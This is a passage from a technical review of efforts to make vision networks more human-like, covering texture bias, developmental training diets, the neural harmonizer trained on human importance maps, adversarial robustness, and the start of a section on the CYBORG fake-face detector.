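A narrower version of the original observation still holds. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, CNNs with standard ImageNet training choose the texture far more often than people do. Hermann et al. and Kim et al. both replicated this preference for texture in standard networks. The size of the gap between networks and people is uncertain, because the images bias networks towards texture, while the icons and unclear textures may bias people towards shape.

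Ordinary changes to the training pictures can reverse a CNN's preference for texture without changing the network's design, so the evidence does not support the stronger claim that CNNs prefer texture by nature. In January 2026, Sawada and colleagues still described texture bias as inherent in the convolutional architecture.

It is also doubtful that standard CNNs recognise everyday photographs mainly by texture. They lose more accuracy when someone breaks up small contours than when someone smooths surfaces, even if the size of that difference is open to question. Some of the dispute comes down to terms. The BagNets show that a network can classify most ImageNet pictures from small patches, and such a patch may contain both a surface pattern and a fragment of contour. Geirhos and colleagues counted success with small patches as evidence for texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the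 fragments as local shape. On either description, a standard CNN uses small-scale detail more than people do and copes less well when the arrangement of the whole is all that remains. (A test of more than 200 networks on global shape, covered with the large models, examines this arrangement directly.)

Researchers have begun to use both kinds of test together. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a CNN partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks up mostly edges. The CNN chose shape much more often than a standard network on cue-conflict images, and it lost accuracy faster when the team shuffled pieces of the picture. Citing Burgert and colleagues, they describe the cue-conflict result as a shift in preference, not proof that the network relies less on texture. The network handled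 fine-grained noise better than the standard one but did worse on heavily pixelated images, where the edges it had learned to use were broken.

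## The developmental visual diet: showing a network what a growing child sees

Stylized-ImageNet pushes networks towards shape with pictures unlike anything people see as they grow up. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training pictures to mimic how human eyesight matures between birth and age 25. A network on this "developmental visual diet" (DVD) starts with blurred, grey pictures that lack faint detail, and the pictures gain sharpness, colour and detail as training goes on. The method relies on measurements of human eyesight but needs no human judgments about the training images beyond the usual category labels.

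Part of the motivation comes from children born with cataracts. Some of them have lasting trouble perceiving how the parts of a face are arranged, even after surgery. One explanation is that their sight was too sharp when it began, so they missed the blurred stage of normal development, though spending their first weeks or months seeing very little may also matter. From 2018 onwards, several teams tried the idea by training networks with a few fixed levels of blur, from blurry to clear or the reverse. According to *Getting into Shape* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the DVD work, this improved robustness and shape bias but left networks far below human level.

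### From eyesight to a training schedule

Lu and colleagues collected measurements from about two dozen publications and fitted a smooth curve to the development of each of three visual abilities. Visual acuity, the ability to see fine detail, matures faster than contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences in brightness. Colour sensitivity rises from zero in newborns to the adult level. Each curve controls one change to the training pictures.

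Acuity determines the blur. Eye tests express acuity as a fraction: someone with 20/600 vision sees at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 600. For a picture w pixels wide and an acuity of x, the width of the blur in pixels is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x).

Contrast sensitivity determines which faint parts of the picture disappear. A computer first uses a Fourier transform to describe the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to very fine. It deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold T and turns the rest back into a picture. The threshold is

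T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P is the power of the strongest pattern, t is the simulated age in months, and C is the contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The setting β fixes the threshold at birth, and λ is the age after which the threshold starts to fall faster. Blur weakens all fine detail, but this step keeps a fine pattern that is strong enough and deletes a coarse one that is too faint.

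For colour, the computer mixes the picture with a grey copy of itself:

new picture = (1 − S) × grey picture + S × colour picture,

where S is the colour sensitivity, again from 0 to 1.

Age advances with each epoch, which is one pass through all the training pictures. At two months per epoch, a network reaches age 25 after 150 epochs, halfway through the 300 epochs of training. Suppose a network training at this pace, with β = 0.0001 and λ = 150, is shown a photograph of a tabby cat 224 pixels wide. The sensitivities in this example are round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic. In the first epoch, with 20/600 vision and no contrast or colour sensitivity, the picture is grey and has a blur of about 9 pixels. It also loses every pattern with less than 1/10,000 of the strongest pattern's power. The stripes disappear, leaving a soft patch roughly in the shape of a cat.

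After 30 epochs the simulated age is five. If acuity is 20/40 and contrast and colour sensitivity are both 0.5, the blur has shrunk to 0.6 pixels, the contrast threshold has halved and the colours are at half strength. By epoch 90, at age 15, a contrast sensitivity of 0.9 puts the threshold at about 1/120,000. At epoch 150 the picture has full colour, the threshold is zero and the remaining blur of 0.3 pixels is negligible.

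The team does not claim that the pictures show what a baby sees. Immature eyes and an immature brain both limit a child's performance in eyesight tests, but the diet represents their combined effect by degrading only the image. *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks* (Mohapatra, 2026) also filters images by age, but studies a small network that is still learning from the filtered images. At the newborn stage, a toy's position could not be read from that network at all, though a network trained directly on the same filtered input captured 57% of the variation in position. Poor input was therefore only part of what limited the simulated newborn.

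### Shape bias and hidden shapes

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on mini-ecoset, which has 280,000 images. More shape bias generally meant less accuracy, so they chose three versions: one favouring recognition performance (DVD-P), one favouring shape (DVD-S) and a balanced one (DVD-B). They then trained these versions on the full ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, without further tuning. All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s.

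| Training | Months per epoch | Shape bias, mini-ecoset | Shape bias, ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 32% | 34% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 73% | 70% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 82% | 83% |
| DVD-S | 1 | 94% | 90% |

On ecoset, DVD-P was slightly more accurate than the standard network (65.0% against 63.0%), while DVD-B was 4.3 percentage points less accurate. DVD-P therefore reached a shape bias of 70% without losing ordinary accuracy. DVD-S had a shape bias within the human range, which runs from 88% in children aged four to six to about 96% in adults. This was higher than that of every other network in the comparison, including much larger ones trained on images and text. The developmental visual diet also raised shape bias in eight other designs, including vision transformers, and in networks trained on ImageNet.

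These percentages are medians over the 16 object categories of the cue-conflict test, so they are not directly comparable with the overall scores given for Stylized-ImageNet. The team also selected its settings partly by their shape bias, which makes a high score on that test less surprising. (The doubts about the test, covered in the previous section, apply here too.)

A second test, IllusionBench, is more informative because the diet's settings were not chosen with it in mind. Each of its 6,874 images shows a scene, such as a forest or a medieval village, arranged to form a simple shape, such as a guitar or a cat. People see these shapes easily. The table gives the share of images for which each network's answer matched the shape.

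| Network | Hidden shape named |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DVD-S | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ViT-L (a large vision transformer) | 17.1% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 16.7% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-P | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 14.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8.7% |

The network trained on stylized images has a high shape bias on the cue-conflict test but does little better here than the other conventional networks. Choosing shape over texture and assembling a shape from scattered parts are evidently different abilities. DVD-S assembles more of the shapes than these networks do, but it still misses nearly two-thirds of them.

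The comparison with the three chatbot models, all since superseded, is weaker. Lu and colleagues write that they told these models to look for the shape, but in the prompt printed in their methods, they only asked for the best of 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that answered with the scene was following that prompt correctly. The scores show what these models name by default, and the models might have found more shapes if asked to look for them.

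### Damaged and attacked images

The team tested the networks on 16 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. At high severity, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the standard network on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pictures with quality defects such as heavy compression. As blur increased, DVD-B's accuracy on objects and faces fell at roughly the same rate as that of 20 human participants. This result is not surprising, since the diet includes blur, but the gains on noise and weather are more impressive because the diet contains neither.

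Lu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the use of shape, but the contrast step may explain it more directly. Noise adds many weak patterns to an image, and a network that learned its first categories from pictures without weak patterns may give such patterns little weight. Robustness increased from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S in most tests, but shape bias and exposure to degraded pictures increased together, so this trend cannot separate the two explanations.

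The diet also helped against adversarial examples. Under projected gradient descent, an attack that adjusts the pixels in many small steps, accuracy was 39% for DVD-B and 11% for the standard network. Under a one-step attack, it was 40% and 17%. But these attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The strongest adversarial training in the same study used changes nearly 16 times as large. DVD-B also did better than adversarially trained networks on random noise, which the study counts as an attack, although it is closer to a common corruption than to an adversarial example.

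Adversarial training took 4.6 times as much computing time as the diet. Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026), which reported the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, quotes the senior researcher Tim Kietzmann as saying that the diet hardly affects training time. The diet adds no computing time when the network is in use, because the test pictures are unaltered.

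### Contrast does most of the work

Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three abilities to find out which one matters. Blur alone raised shape bias from 34% to 41%, and blur with colour raised it to 44%. Contrast development alone raised it to 73%, compared with 85% for all three together in this experiment. Contrast development was also the main source of robustness. Blur and colour helped with blurred and compressed images but did little against noise or weather. The team trained only one network per condition, which is enough to establish a 30-point difference but not a 3-point one.

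This result may explain why earlier studies, which concentrated on blur, had modest gains. Lu and colleagues propose that strong coarse patterns carry the layout of an object, while weak patterns carry mostly texture, even when they are coarse. The contrast threshold removes the weak coarse patterns, which blur leaves in place. The two steps overlap because the finest patterns in most photographs are also among the weakest, so the threshold removes many of those too.

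### A diet based on the first year

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar diet for self-supervised learning, which trains a network without category labels. The network learns to give similar representations to different versions of the same picture. The researchers then keep its weights fixed and train a simple classifier on the representations.

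Their diet imitates only the first year of life. Colour rises in five stages from about a quarter of full strength, and blur falls in five stages from a width of 4 pixels to none. The third ingredient is continuity in time, rather than contrast. The network trains on video frames and learns to represent neighbouring frames similarly, much as a baby sees a toy turn gradually. In the full version, called CombDiet, this infant phase fills the first 30 of 100 epochs. Standard training follows, and the continuity training continues alongside it.

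Cai and colleagues trained four networks on about 35,000 frames from a camera worn on a child's head. SimCLR and DINO are self-supervised learning methods. The corruption error is measured on damaged ImageNet pictures, and lower is better. "Shuffled" means the infant stages came in random order.

| Network | Corruption error: CombDiet | Corruption error: shuffled | Corruption error: standard | Shape bias: CombDiet | Shape bias: standard |
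|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 71.5 | 80.2 | 77.0 | 29.1% | 19.8% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.3 | 45.1% | 41.1% |
| DINO, ViT | 70.3 | 77.5 | 70.2 | 19.2% | 19.1% |
| DINO, ResNet | 66.7 | 89.6 | 77.4 | 24.0% | 19.3% |

Three of the four networks became more robust than with standard training. Accuracy on undamaged ImageNet pictures changed little, rising in two networks and falling in two. The evidence on shape is much weaker than the paper suggests, because it comes from only three object categories and two of the four differences in shape bias are small compared with the uncertainty. On silhouettes, CombDiet raised the accuracy of the DINO vision transformer from 51.1% to 62.2% but lowered that of the SimCLR ResNet from 54.4% to 41.1%.

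Both studies find that gradually improving the pictures makes networks more robust, but only Lu and colleagues find a large rise in shape bias. The other study's lack of a contrast stage could account for much of this difference, since Lu and colleagues got a shape bias of only 44% when they used blur and colour without contrast. The two studies also differ in their training data, their use of labels and how they calculate shape bias, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

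### Development or data augmentation

Blur, greyscale and lower contrast are also common forms of data augmentation. Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to 62% with such augmentations and longer training. The developmental diet might therefore work because it shows networks more varied pictures, and the order of the pictures might not matter.

Two controls by Lu and colleagues suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Their standard network already received random blur and greyscale during training, so the diet's gains come on top of ordinary augmentation. They also trained networks on the same simulated ages in random order. Across three training runs, the networks trained in the natural order kept a clearly higher shape bias after the first 20 simulated months, even though that order ends with sharp pictures full of texture, which might be expected to bring the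 texture preference back. The team reports the random-order control only for shape bias, not for corrupted images.

Cai and colleagues did test how training order affects robustness to image corruption, in a simpler experiment that varied only colour. Their SimCLR ResNet had a corruption error of 90.8 when trained on full-colour pictures throughout. Mixing all the colour levels at random lowered the error to 87.3, and presenting them in the natural order, from grey to colour, lowered it to 84.8. More than half of the gain therefore came from variety and the rest from order. The reverse order gave the highest error, 94.1. Part of the benefit of the natural order may come from finishing training on pictures that resemble the test images.

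CombDiet addresses that last possibility, because the ordered and shuffled versions both finish with 70 epochs of standard training, and the ordered version still does better in all four networks. But the shuffled networks are a poor baseline, because they all had higher corruption errors than networks given standard training. In another experiment with 50 categories, one shuffled network reached only 16.8% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for standard training. Something evidently went wrong in that network's training beyond the loss of a helpful order. Comparing CombDiet with standard training has a different problem, because CombDiet also adds continuity between frames.

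Neither study tests contrast, the most effective ingredient, in the same way as colour. That would require giving a network a random contrast threshold for every picture, drawn from the same range as the developmental schedule, and comparing both shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images.

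## The neural harmonizer: training networks on the regions people find important

Stylized pictures and the developmental diet change the images a network learns from, but the network must still learn which parts of them matter. The neural harmonizer leaves the images unchanged and adds data on which parts people find important. During training, it maps the pixels that affect the network's output and compares this map with the regions people chose in the same photograph. The loss is higher when the two differ. The method needs human maps for a very large number of photographs, so researchers at Brown University built two online games to collect them.

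### Clicktionary and ClickMe

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Clicktionary, a game for two people. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph, while the other, the student, sees a blank screen. After the teacher clicks, the game shows the student small squares of the photograph along the path of the teacher's cursor, until the student types the name of the object. Each square must lie close to the one before. Pairs score better when they need fewer squares, which encourages teachers to begin with the most useful part. The importance map is the average number of squares that covered each pixel.

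The game produced maps for 200 ImageNet photographs in two experiments. Average maps from two random halves of the players had a rank correlation of 0.88 in one experiment and 0.79 in the other, so people largely agreed on which regions matter. Maps from a third experiment correlated at only 0.14 with maps of where people direct their attention when they have no task, which showed that the regions people find important are not simply the ones that attract attention.

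Clicktionary could not grow much further, because every game needed two people at the same time. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaced the student with a network. In its game, ClickMe, a player saw a photograph with its category name and painted over the most informative parts. The network received only those parts and had seven seconds to include the right category among its five best guesses. Faster recognition earned more points, and the best players won gift cards.

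In 2017, 1,235 people produced 472,946 maps of the regions they found important in 196,499 photographs. They usually marked the faces of animals and the wheels, cockpits or fronts of vehicles. Two people's maps of the same photograph correlated at 0.58 on average, compared with 0.18 for maps of two different photographs. Each photograph has only about 2.4 maps on average, so many of the individual importance maps are rough.

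The team found no sign that players had learned to mark whatever helped the network. The 200 most active players succeeded in 53.6% of rounds in both the first and the second half of their games. In a separate experiment, 120 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. When pixels appeared in order of their importance in ClickMe maps, accuracy reached its maximum with 6% of them visible. When the order came from maps of what people attend to without a task, they needed the whole picture to reach maximum accuracy. The regions in ClickMe maps are enough for fast recognition, although people may also use other evidence when they can see everything.

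### An earlier method: training attention

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues also used the maps for training. They gave a ResNet-50 attention modules, which learn to strengthen or weaken the network's responses at each location. An extra term in the loss penalised differences between the modules' activity and the ClickMe map.

For comparison, they trained another network with plain rectangles drawn around each ClickMe map. The table gives the share of wrong first guesses and how closely the network's attention matches the human maps. A match of 100 equals the agreement between two players.

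| Extra training signal | Error, ClickMe photographs only | Error, all of ImageNet | Match with human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 27.3% | 64.2 |
| Rectangles | 58.1% | 27.2% | 76.4 |
| ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 26.2% | 88.6 |

The details of the maps evidently mattered, since rectangles gave almost no benefit on the full dataset and made results worse on the smaller one. But the method depended on the attention modules. When the team applied the maps directly to the internal responses of an ordinary ResNet-50, the match with people fell from 43.6 to 31.2. A more general method would have to work on networks of any design.

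### The comparison of 84 networks

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, first measured how closely existing networks matched the ClickMe maps. They computed a gradient map for each network and photograph. A gradient map records, for each pixel, the rate at which the network's output changes as that pixel changes. They chose this method because it works on every network and has no settings to adjust.

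The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the pixels of the two maps, divided by a noise ceiling of 0.66, the average correlation between maps from random halves of the human players. A score of 100% therefore means that a network matches one half of the players as well as the other half does.

Of the 84 networks, the CNN DenseNet121 matched people best, but its score was only 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 22%, the same as BagNet-33, a small-patch network with only 63% accuracy. Fel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and human alignment. They found a similar pattern with the Clicktionary maps and after shrinking all the ClickMe maps by a factor of 4 or 16, which removes fine noise.

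These scores look even lower when compared with a simple control. Photographers tend to put objects in the middle of the frame, so the average of all ClickMe maps is a bright patch in the centre. This average contains no information about any particular photograph, yet only 42 of the 84 networks matched the individual maps better than it did. The trade-off was therefore found among networks that mostly do little better than guessing that the object is in the middle.

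### Building the harmonizer loss

The harmonizer trains a network to produce gradient maps that resemble maps of the regions people find important. Subtracting one map from the other would not work well, so the calculation uses several steps, each of which solves a particular problem.

People paint their maps with a wide brush, so the maps are not accurate to the pixel. Fel and colleagues therefore compare human and network maps at several scales, using a Gaussian pyramid, a series of copies each blurrier and smaller than the one before. If a network relies on a spot next to the one people marked, the two maps will differ at the finest scale but match at the coarser ones.

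The two maps also use different units. A human map records how often players chose each pixel, while a gradient can be any number. Standardisation removes this difference by subtracting each map's mean from its values and dividing the results by the map's standard deviation. The next step sets negative values to zero, which limits the comparison to regions of above-average importance in each map.

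The distance between the resulting maps is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Adding this up over all levels of the pyramid gives the alignment term in the full loss:

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + classification loss + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map. Pᵢ is level i of the pyramid, z is standardisation, and ⁺ means the positive part. The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy. The last term sums the squares of the network's weights θⱼ, which discourages large weights. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the alignment term and the weight penalty count, respectively.

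Suppose a picture has only four pixels in a row and people find only the last one important, so their map is (0, 0, 0, 4). Network A relies on the third pixel, and network B on the first. The human map has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. Standardising turns each 0 into (0 − 1) / 1.73 = −0.58 and the 4 into (4 − 1) / 1.73 = 1.73, and the negative values then become 0. For the coarser level, this example averages each pair of neighbours instead of using a Gaussian blur.

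| | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine map | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Standardised, positive part | 0, 0, 0, 1.73 | 0, 0, 1.73, 0 | 1.73, 0, 0, 0 |
| Distance from people | – | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Coarse map | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Standardised, positive part | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Distance from people | – | 0 | 1.41 |
| Sum of distances | – | 2.45 | 3.86 |

At the fine level, both networks are √(1.73² + 1.73²) = 2.45 away from people. Only the coarse level shows that network A relies on a region close to the right one. If both networks give the correct label a probability of 0.9, their classification loss is the same, about 0.1, so ordinary training would not favor either one. With λ₁ = 1 and no weight penalty, the total loss is about 2.6 for network A and 4.0 for network B.

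Lowering this loss requires computing how each weight affects the gradient map, which means taking a derivative of a derivative. Any network that allows this can use the harmonizer without attention modules or other changes to its design. Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet and used the alignment term only for photographs with ClickMe maps, roughly one in six.

### Results of harmonizing

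The team harmonized four networks. A vision transformer changed the most. Its match with the ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, nearly twice the best score among the 84 standard networks, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50, both CNNs, also improved in alignment and accuracy, while EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. The team tested the networks on photographs that were not in the training set, so the networks had not simply memorised the human maps.

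The gains in accuracy call for more caution. Fel and colleagues checked that VGG16 and ResNet-50 reached their published accuracy when trained in the same way without human maps. They don't describe a similar check for the vision transformer, so a better training procedure may explain part of its 4% gain.

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) contains scores for a larger set of 14 harmonized networks. ConvNeXt Tiny is a small CNN, and MaxViT Tiny is a small vision transformer.

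| Harmonized network | ImageNet accuracy | Match with ClickMe maps |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny (six versions) | 75.4–75.9% | 71.1–74.5% |
| MaxViT Tiny (four versions) | 78.1–78.6% | 45.3–59.0% |

All of these networks match people better than any of the 84 did before harmonizing, but the conflict with accuracy has not disappeared. Giving the alignment term more weight in MaxViT Tiny raised the match from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered accuracy by half a point. None of the 14 comes near the 85.8% accuracy of the best standard network. The team harmonized only networks trained on ImageNet alone, so these results leave open whether the method would work as well on a network such as CLIP. (Harmonized networks also predict recordings from the visual cortex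 better, as Linsley (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, reports.)

### How people and networks use the important regions

Two observers may rely on the same region but need different amounts of it before they recognise the object. Fel and colleagues tested this with 199 people and the 200 Clicktionary photographs, half of them showing animals and half vehicles. Participants saw grey versions in which only part of the object was visible against scrambled noise. The visible part began at the pixel with the highest Clicktionary importance and grew outwards, covering between 1% and 100% of the important pixels. Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, and participants had 550 milliseconds in all to answer "animal" or "not animal". (An appendix to the paper gives the limit as 650 milliseconds.)

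The team gave the networks the same pictures and counted an answer as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 ImageNet categories was an animal. They divided each observer's accuracy by that observer's accuracy on the complete pictures, so the curves show how quickly accuracy rises as more of the object appears. Among standard networks, BagNet-33 had the most human-like curve, and more accurate networks again tended to be less like people. The standard vision transformer needed more of the object than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. The harmonized version followed the human curve much more closely, although its training included no data from this experiment.

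That last result is less surprising than it seems, because the experiment shows only the kind of region that the harmonizer teaches a network to rely on. A network that depends on faces and wheels will lose less of the information it uses than one that also depends on grass and sky, even if it combines the parts of a face differently from a person. Small grey fragments in noise are also unlike ordinary training data, which could hurt some networks more than others for reasons unrelated to their strategy.

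For standard networks, the match with ClickMe maps correlated with the match on this test (0.51), but the match with Clicktionary maps did not correlate significantly (0.21). The location of a network's important pixels is therefore only a limited guide to how the network uses them. With the harmonized networks included, the correlations rose to 0.68 for ClickMe and 0.53 for Clicktionary.

### Whether gradient maps show a network's strategy

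The ClickMe scores for the 84 networks depend on the assumption that a gradient shows what a network relies on. A gradient measures how much a tiny change to a pixel would affect the output, which is not the same as how much that pixel contributed to the decision. If a network already assigns a probability near 1 to "dog", a small change to the dog's face may barely alter the output, even though the face is the reason the probability is so high.

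Other ways of making maps can give very different results. In the Clicktionary study, Linsley and colleagues compared the human maps with three kinds of map from the same network, VGG16. Sensitivity analysis, which includes gradient methods, gave a correlation of 0.03. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the final score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, gave 0.33. Class activation mapping, a method for locating objects, gave 0.10 and 0.06 in the two experiments. Depending on the method, one could conclude that VGG16 has almost nothing in common with people or a moderate amount.

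An experiment in the appendix of the harmonizer paper raises a similar doubt. Fel and colleagues also mapped their vision transformer's attention by tracking how information from each patch spreads through the layers. The correlation with ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the standard network and 0.38 for the harmonized one. By this measure, harmonizing made almost no difference, and the standard transformer already matched people at least about as well as the best gradient map among the 84 networks. Fel and colleagues suggest that the harmonizer changes how a transformer turns information into a decision, not where its attention goes. Another possibility is that training changed the gradients more than the strategy. The masked-image test suggests that it did not change the gradients alone, since the harmonized transformer's behaviour changed too.

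The ranking of networks is also uncertain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks and smoothed gradients, which average out much of the noise in a single gradient map. The best match now came from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. DenseNet121 had been the best in 2022, even though that comparison also included networks trained to resist attacks. The set of networks changed along with the method, so the smoothing may not be the only reason. The new comparison still found that alignment falls among more accurate networks. (Whether newer and larger models continue this trend is a question for the section on large models.)

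### Whether the score penalises networks for being better than people

Fel and colleagues raise the possibility that a network might match people poorly because it uses valid evidence that people miss. They note that ImageNet's labels contain errors, so a very high score may not mean that a network recognises objects better than people do. They consider it equally likely that accurate networks exploit shortcuts in the dataset.

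In their 2025 comparison, Linsley, Feng and Serre measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture and for which human scores exist. About 30% of the networks (111) were within the human range, and only 1% (4) did better than people. Superhuman accuracy can therefore hardly explain why networks across the whole field score low on matching people. Consistent with this, BagNet-33 matched people as poorly as ConvNeXt did, despite being far less accurate.

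But a network can use good evidence that people ignore without outperforming them overall. The habitat behind a bird can be a real clue to its species, yet using it lowers the network's score just as using a photographer's watermark does. The human maps can't be used to tell useful clues from shortcuts, which requires testing the network in new conditions to see which evidence still works.

### Controls with shuffled or generic maps

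The harmonizer adds a second task to training, which could help a network regardless of what the maps contain. The obvious control is to train another network on the same maps, each paired with the wrong photograph. Fel and colleagues do not report this control.

In visual question answering, a network answers written questions about a picture. Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained networks to rely on the regions people marked as relevant, and accuracy improved. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) describes a test in which researchers inverted the maps of these regions, so that training favoured the irrelevant ones. Accuracy stayed within 0.3% of the original result for both methods, so the improvement evidently came from some other effect of the extra training.

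The same could be true of the harmonizer's gains in accuracy, but it is a much less likely explanation for the match with human maps. From shuffled maps, a network could learn little more than that people tend to mark the centre. The average ClickMe map shows how well a network could score with that knowledge alone. That map must score below 38%, because half of the 84 networks beat it and the best of them scored 38%. The harmonized vision transformer scored 72.6%. The experiment with rectangles also suggests that detail in the maps can improve accuracy, though it used a different training method.

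*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) includes the missing control for a related method. It fine-tuned a vision transformer on fixation maps, which record where people's eyes come to rest, then repeated the procedure after pairing each photograph with a different photograph's map. Both networks received the same amount of human data with the same overall statistics, so any difference between them must come from the match between map and photograph. This design would suit the harmonizer well, but results with fixation maps may not carry over to ClickMe maps, because the Clicktionary maps had little in common with maps of attention.

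### Attacks on harmonized networks

Fel and colleagues did not test whether harmonized networks are more robust. *Adversarial Alignment* addresses part of this question, resistance to adversarial examples. Linsley and colleagues tested 283 networks, searching for the smallest change to each of 1,000 photographs that would alter the network's answer. They ran a three-step attack at a given strength, used the result to rule out half the range of possible strengths, and repeated this until the range was very small.

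The team calculated two measures from the attacks. Perturbation tolerance is the average size of the changes that fool the network, so a higher value means an attacker must alter the picture more. Adversarial alignment is the Spearman correlation between the changed pixels and the ClickMe map. The team argues that a network should score well on both, because an attack that has to distort an animal's face is easier to notice and may confuse people too.

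More accurate networks tolerated larger changes (a rank correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy), but the attacks on them fell more often outside the regions people find important (−0.53). The most accurate network, a large vision transformer with 89.6% accuracy, had an adversarial alignment of −0.15, compared with 0.38 for MixNet-L, a CNN with 79.0% accuracy.

Harmonized networks did well on both measures. Attacks on them matched the human maps more closely than attacks on any other network. Without training on attacks, a harmonized ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, about three-fifths of the 23.95 for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. The harmonized network was also about 14% more accurate on ImageNet.

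The match between attacks and human maps follows almost directly from the training, because these attacks use the gradient to decide which pixels to change, and the harmonizer has trained the gradient to be large where people clicked. The higher tolerance is more informative because the loss has no explicit term for it. However, a three-step attack is fairly weak, and a stronger one might succeed with smaller changes. The team tried a slower, more powerful attack on 100 networks and 100 photographs, and the networks kept roughly the same order (correlations of 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment).

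The study did not show the attacked pictures to people, so whether the attacks would also confuse people remains untested. It also did not evaluate the networks on common corruptions or distribution shifts, though the harmonizer may well help with shifts in the background, since it teaches networks to rely less on context.

### Closer maps without human data

Most of this work comes from Thomas Serre's group at Brown University and its collaborators. In one of their recent studies, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), networks came closer to the ClickMe maps without any human maps in their training. The study combined two objectives in one network. The discriminative objective is the usual one of predicting the label, and the generative objective rewards the network for giving realistic pictures a high probability. A setting α controls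 the balance, from only the discriminative objective at 0 to only the generative objective at 1, while the network's design and training data stay the same.

The model's maps matched the ClickMe maps best at α = 0.3, by the harmonizer paper's score. They were scattered at α = 0. Around 0.3 they concentrated on the parts people had marked, and at higher values they became less focused again. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that people pick out the features that best separate categories, which would favour a mostly discriminative objective. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

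No single balance was best on every measure. Error consistency and shape bias came closest to human levels at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6, while the networks best matched people's uncertainty about ambiguous images at 0.8. This is consistent with *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, which found weak agreement between measures. The ImageNet networks in the study that varied α work on a compressed code of each picture instead of its pixels, so their maps may not be directly comparable with those of the 84 networks.

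## CYBORG: adding human annotations to the training of a fake-face detector

The neural harmonizer relied on human maps of almost 200,000 photographs. Specialised tasks often have far less data, so a network is more likely to learn accidental features of its training images. *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021) used human annotations of only 1,821 images for one such task, telling real faces from synthetic ones.

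Earlier work also penalised networks for their explanations. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Andrew Ross and colleagues marked the parts of an input that should not matter and penalised large gradients there. *Trustworthy Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a penalty for inaccurate maps behind right answers and for accurate maps behind wrong ones. Like the harmonizer, CYBORG compares the network's map directly with a human one, but its map takes less computation.

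### Collecting the annotations

The team recruited 363 people online and showed them pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic. Half of the 1,000 synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates faces, and half from SREFI, a method that blends parts of real faces. Participants decided which face was real or which was fake, then highlighted the regions that supported their decision. They answered correctly about 69% of the time. In an earlier study with the same design but no highlighting, people had done no better than chance, perhaps because they spent less time on each pair.

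Boyd and colleagues kept only the annotations that came with correct answers. They averaged these for each image, blurred the result slightly and scaled it from 0 to 1. This gave them maps for 919 real and 902 synthetic faces. People had mostly marked the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and ears.

### The class activation map and the loss

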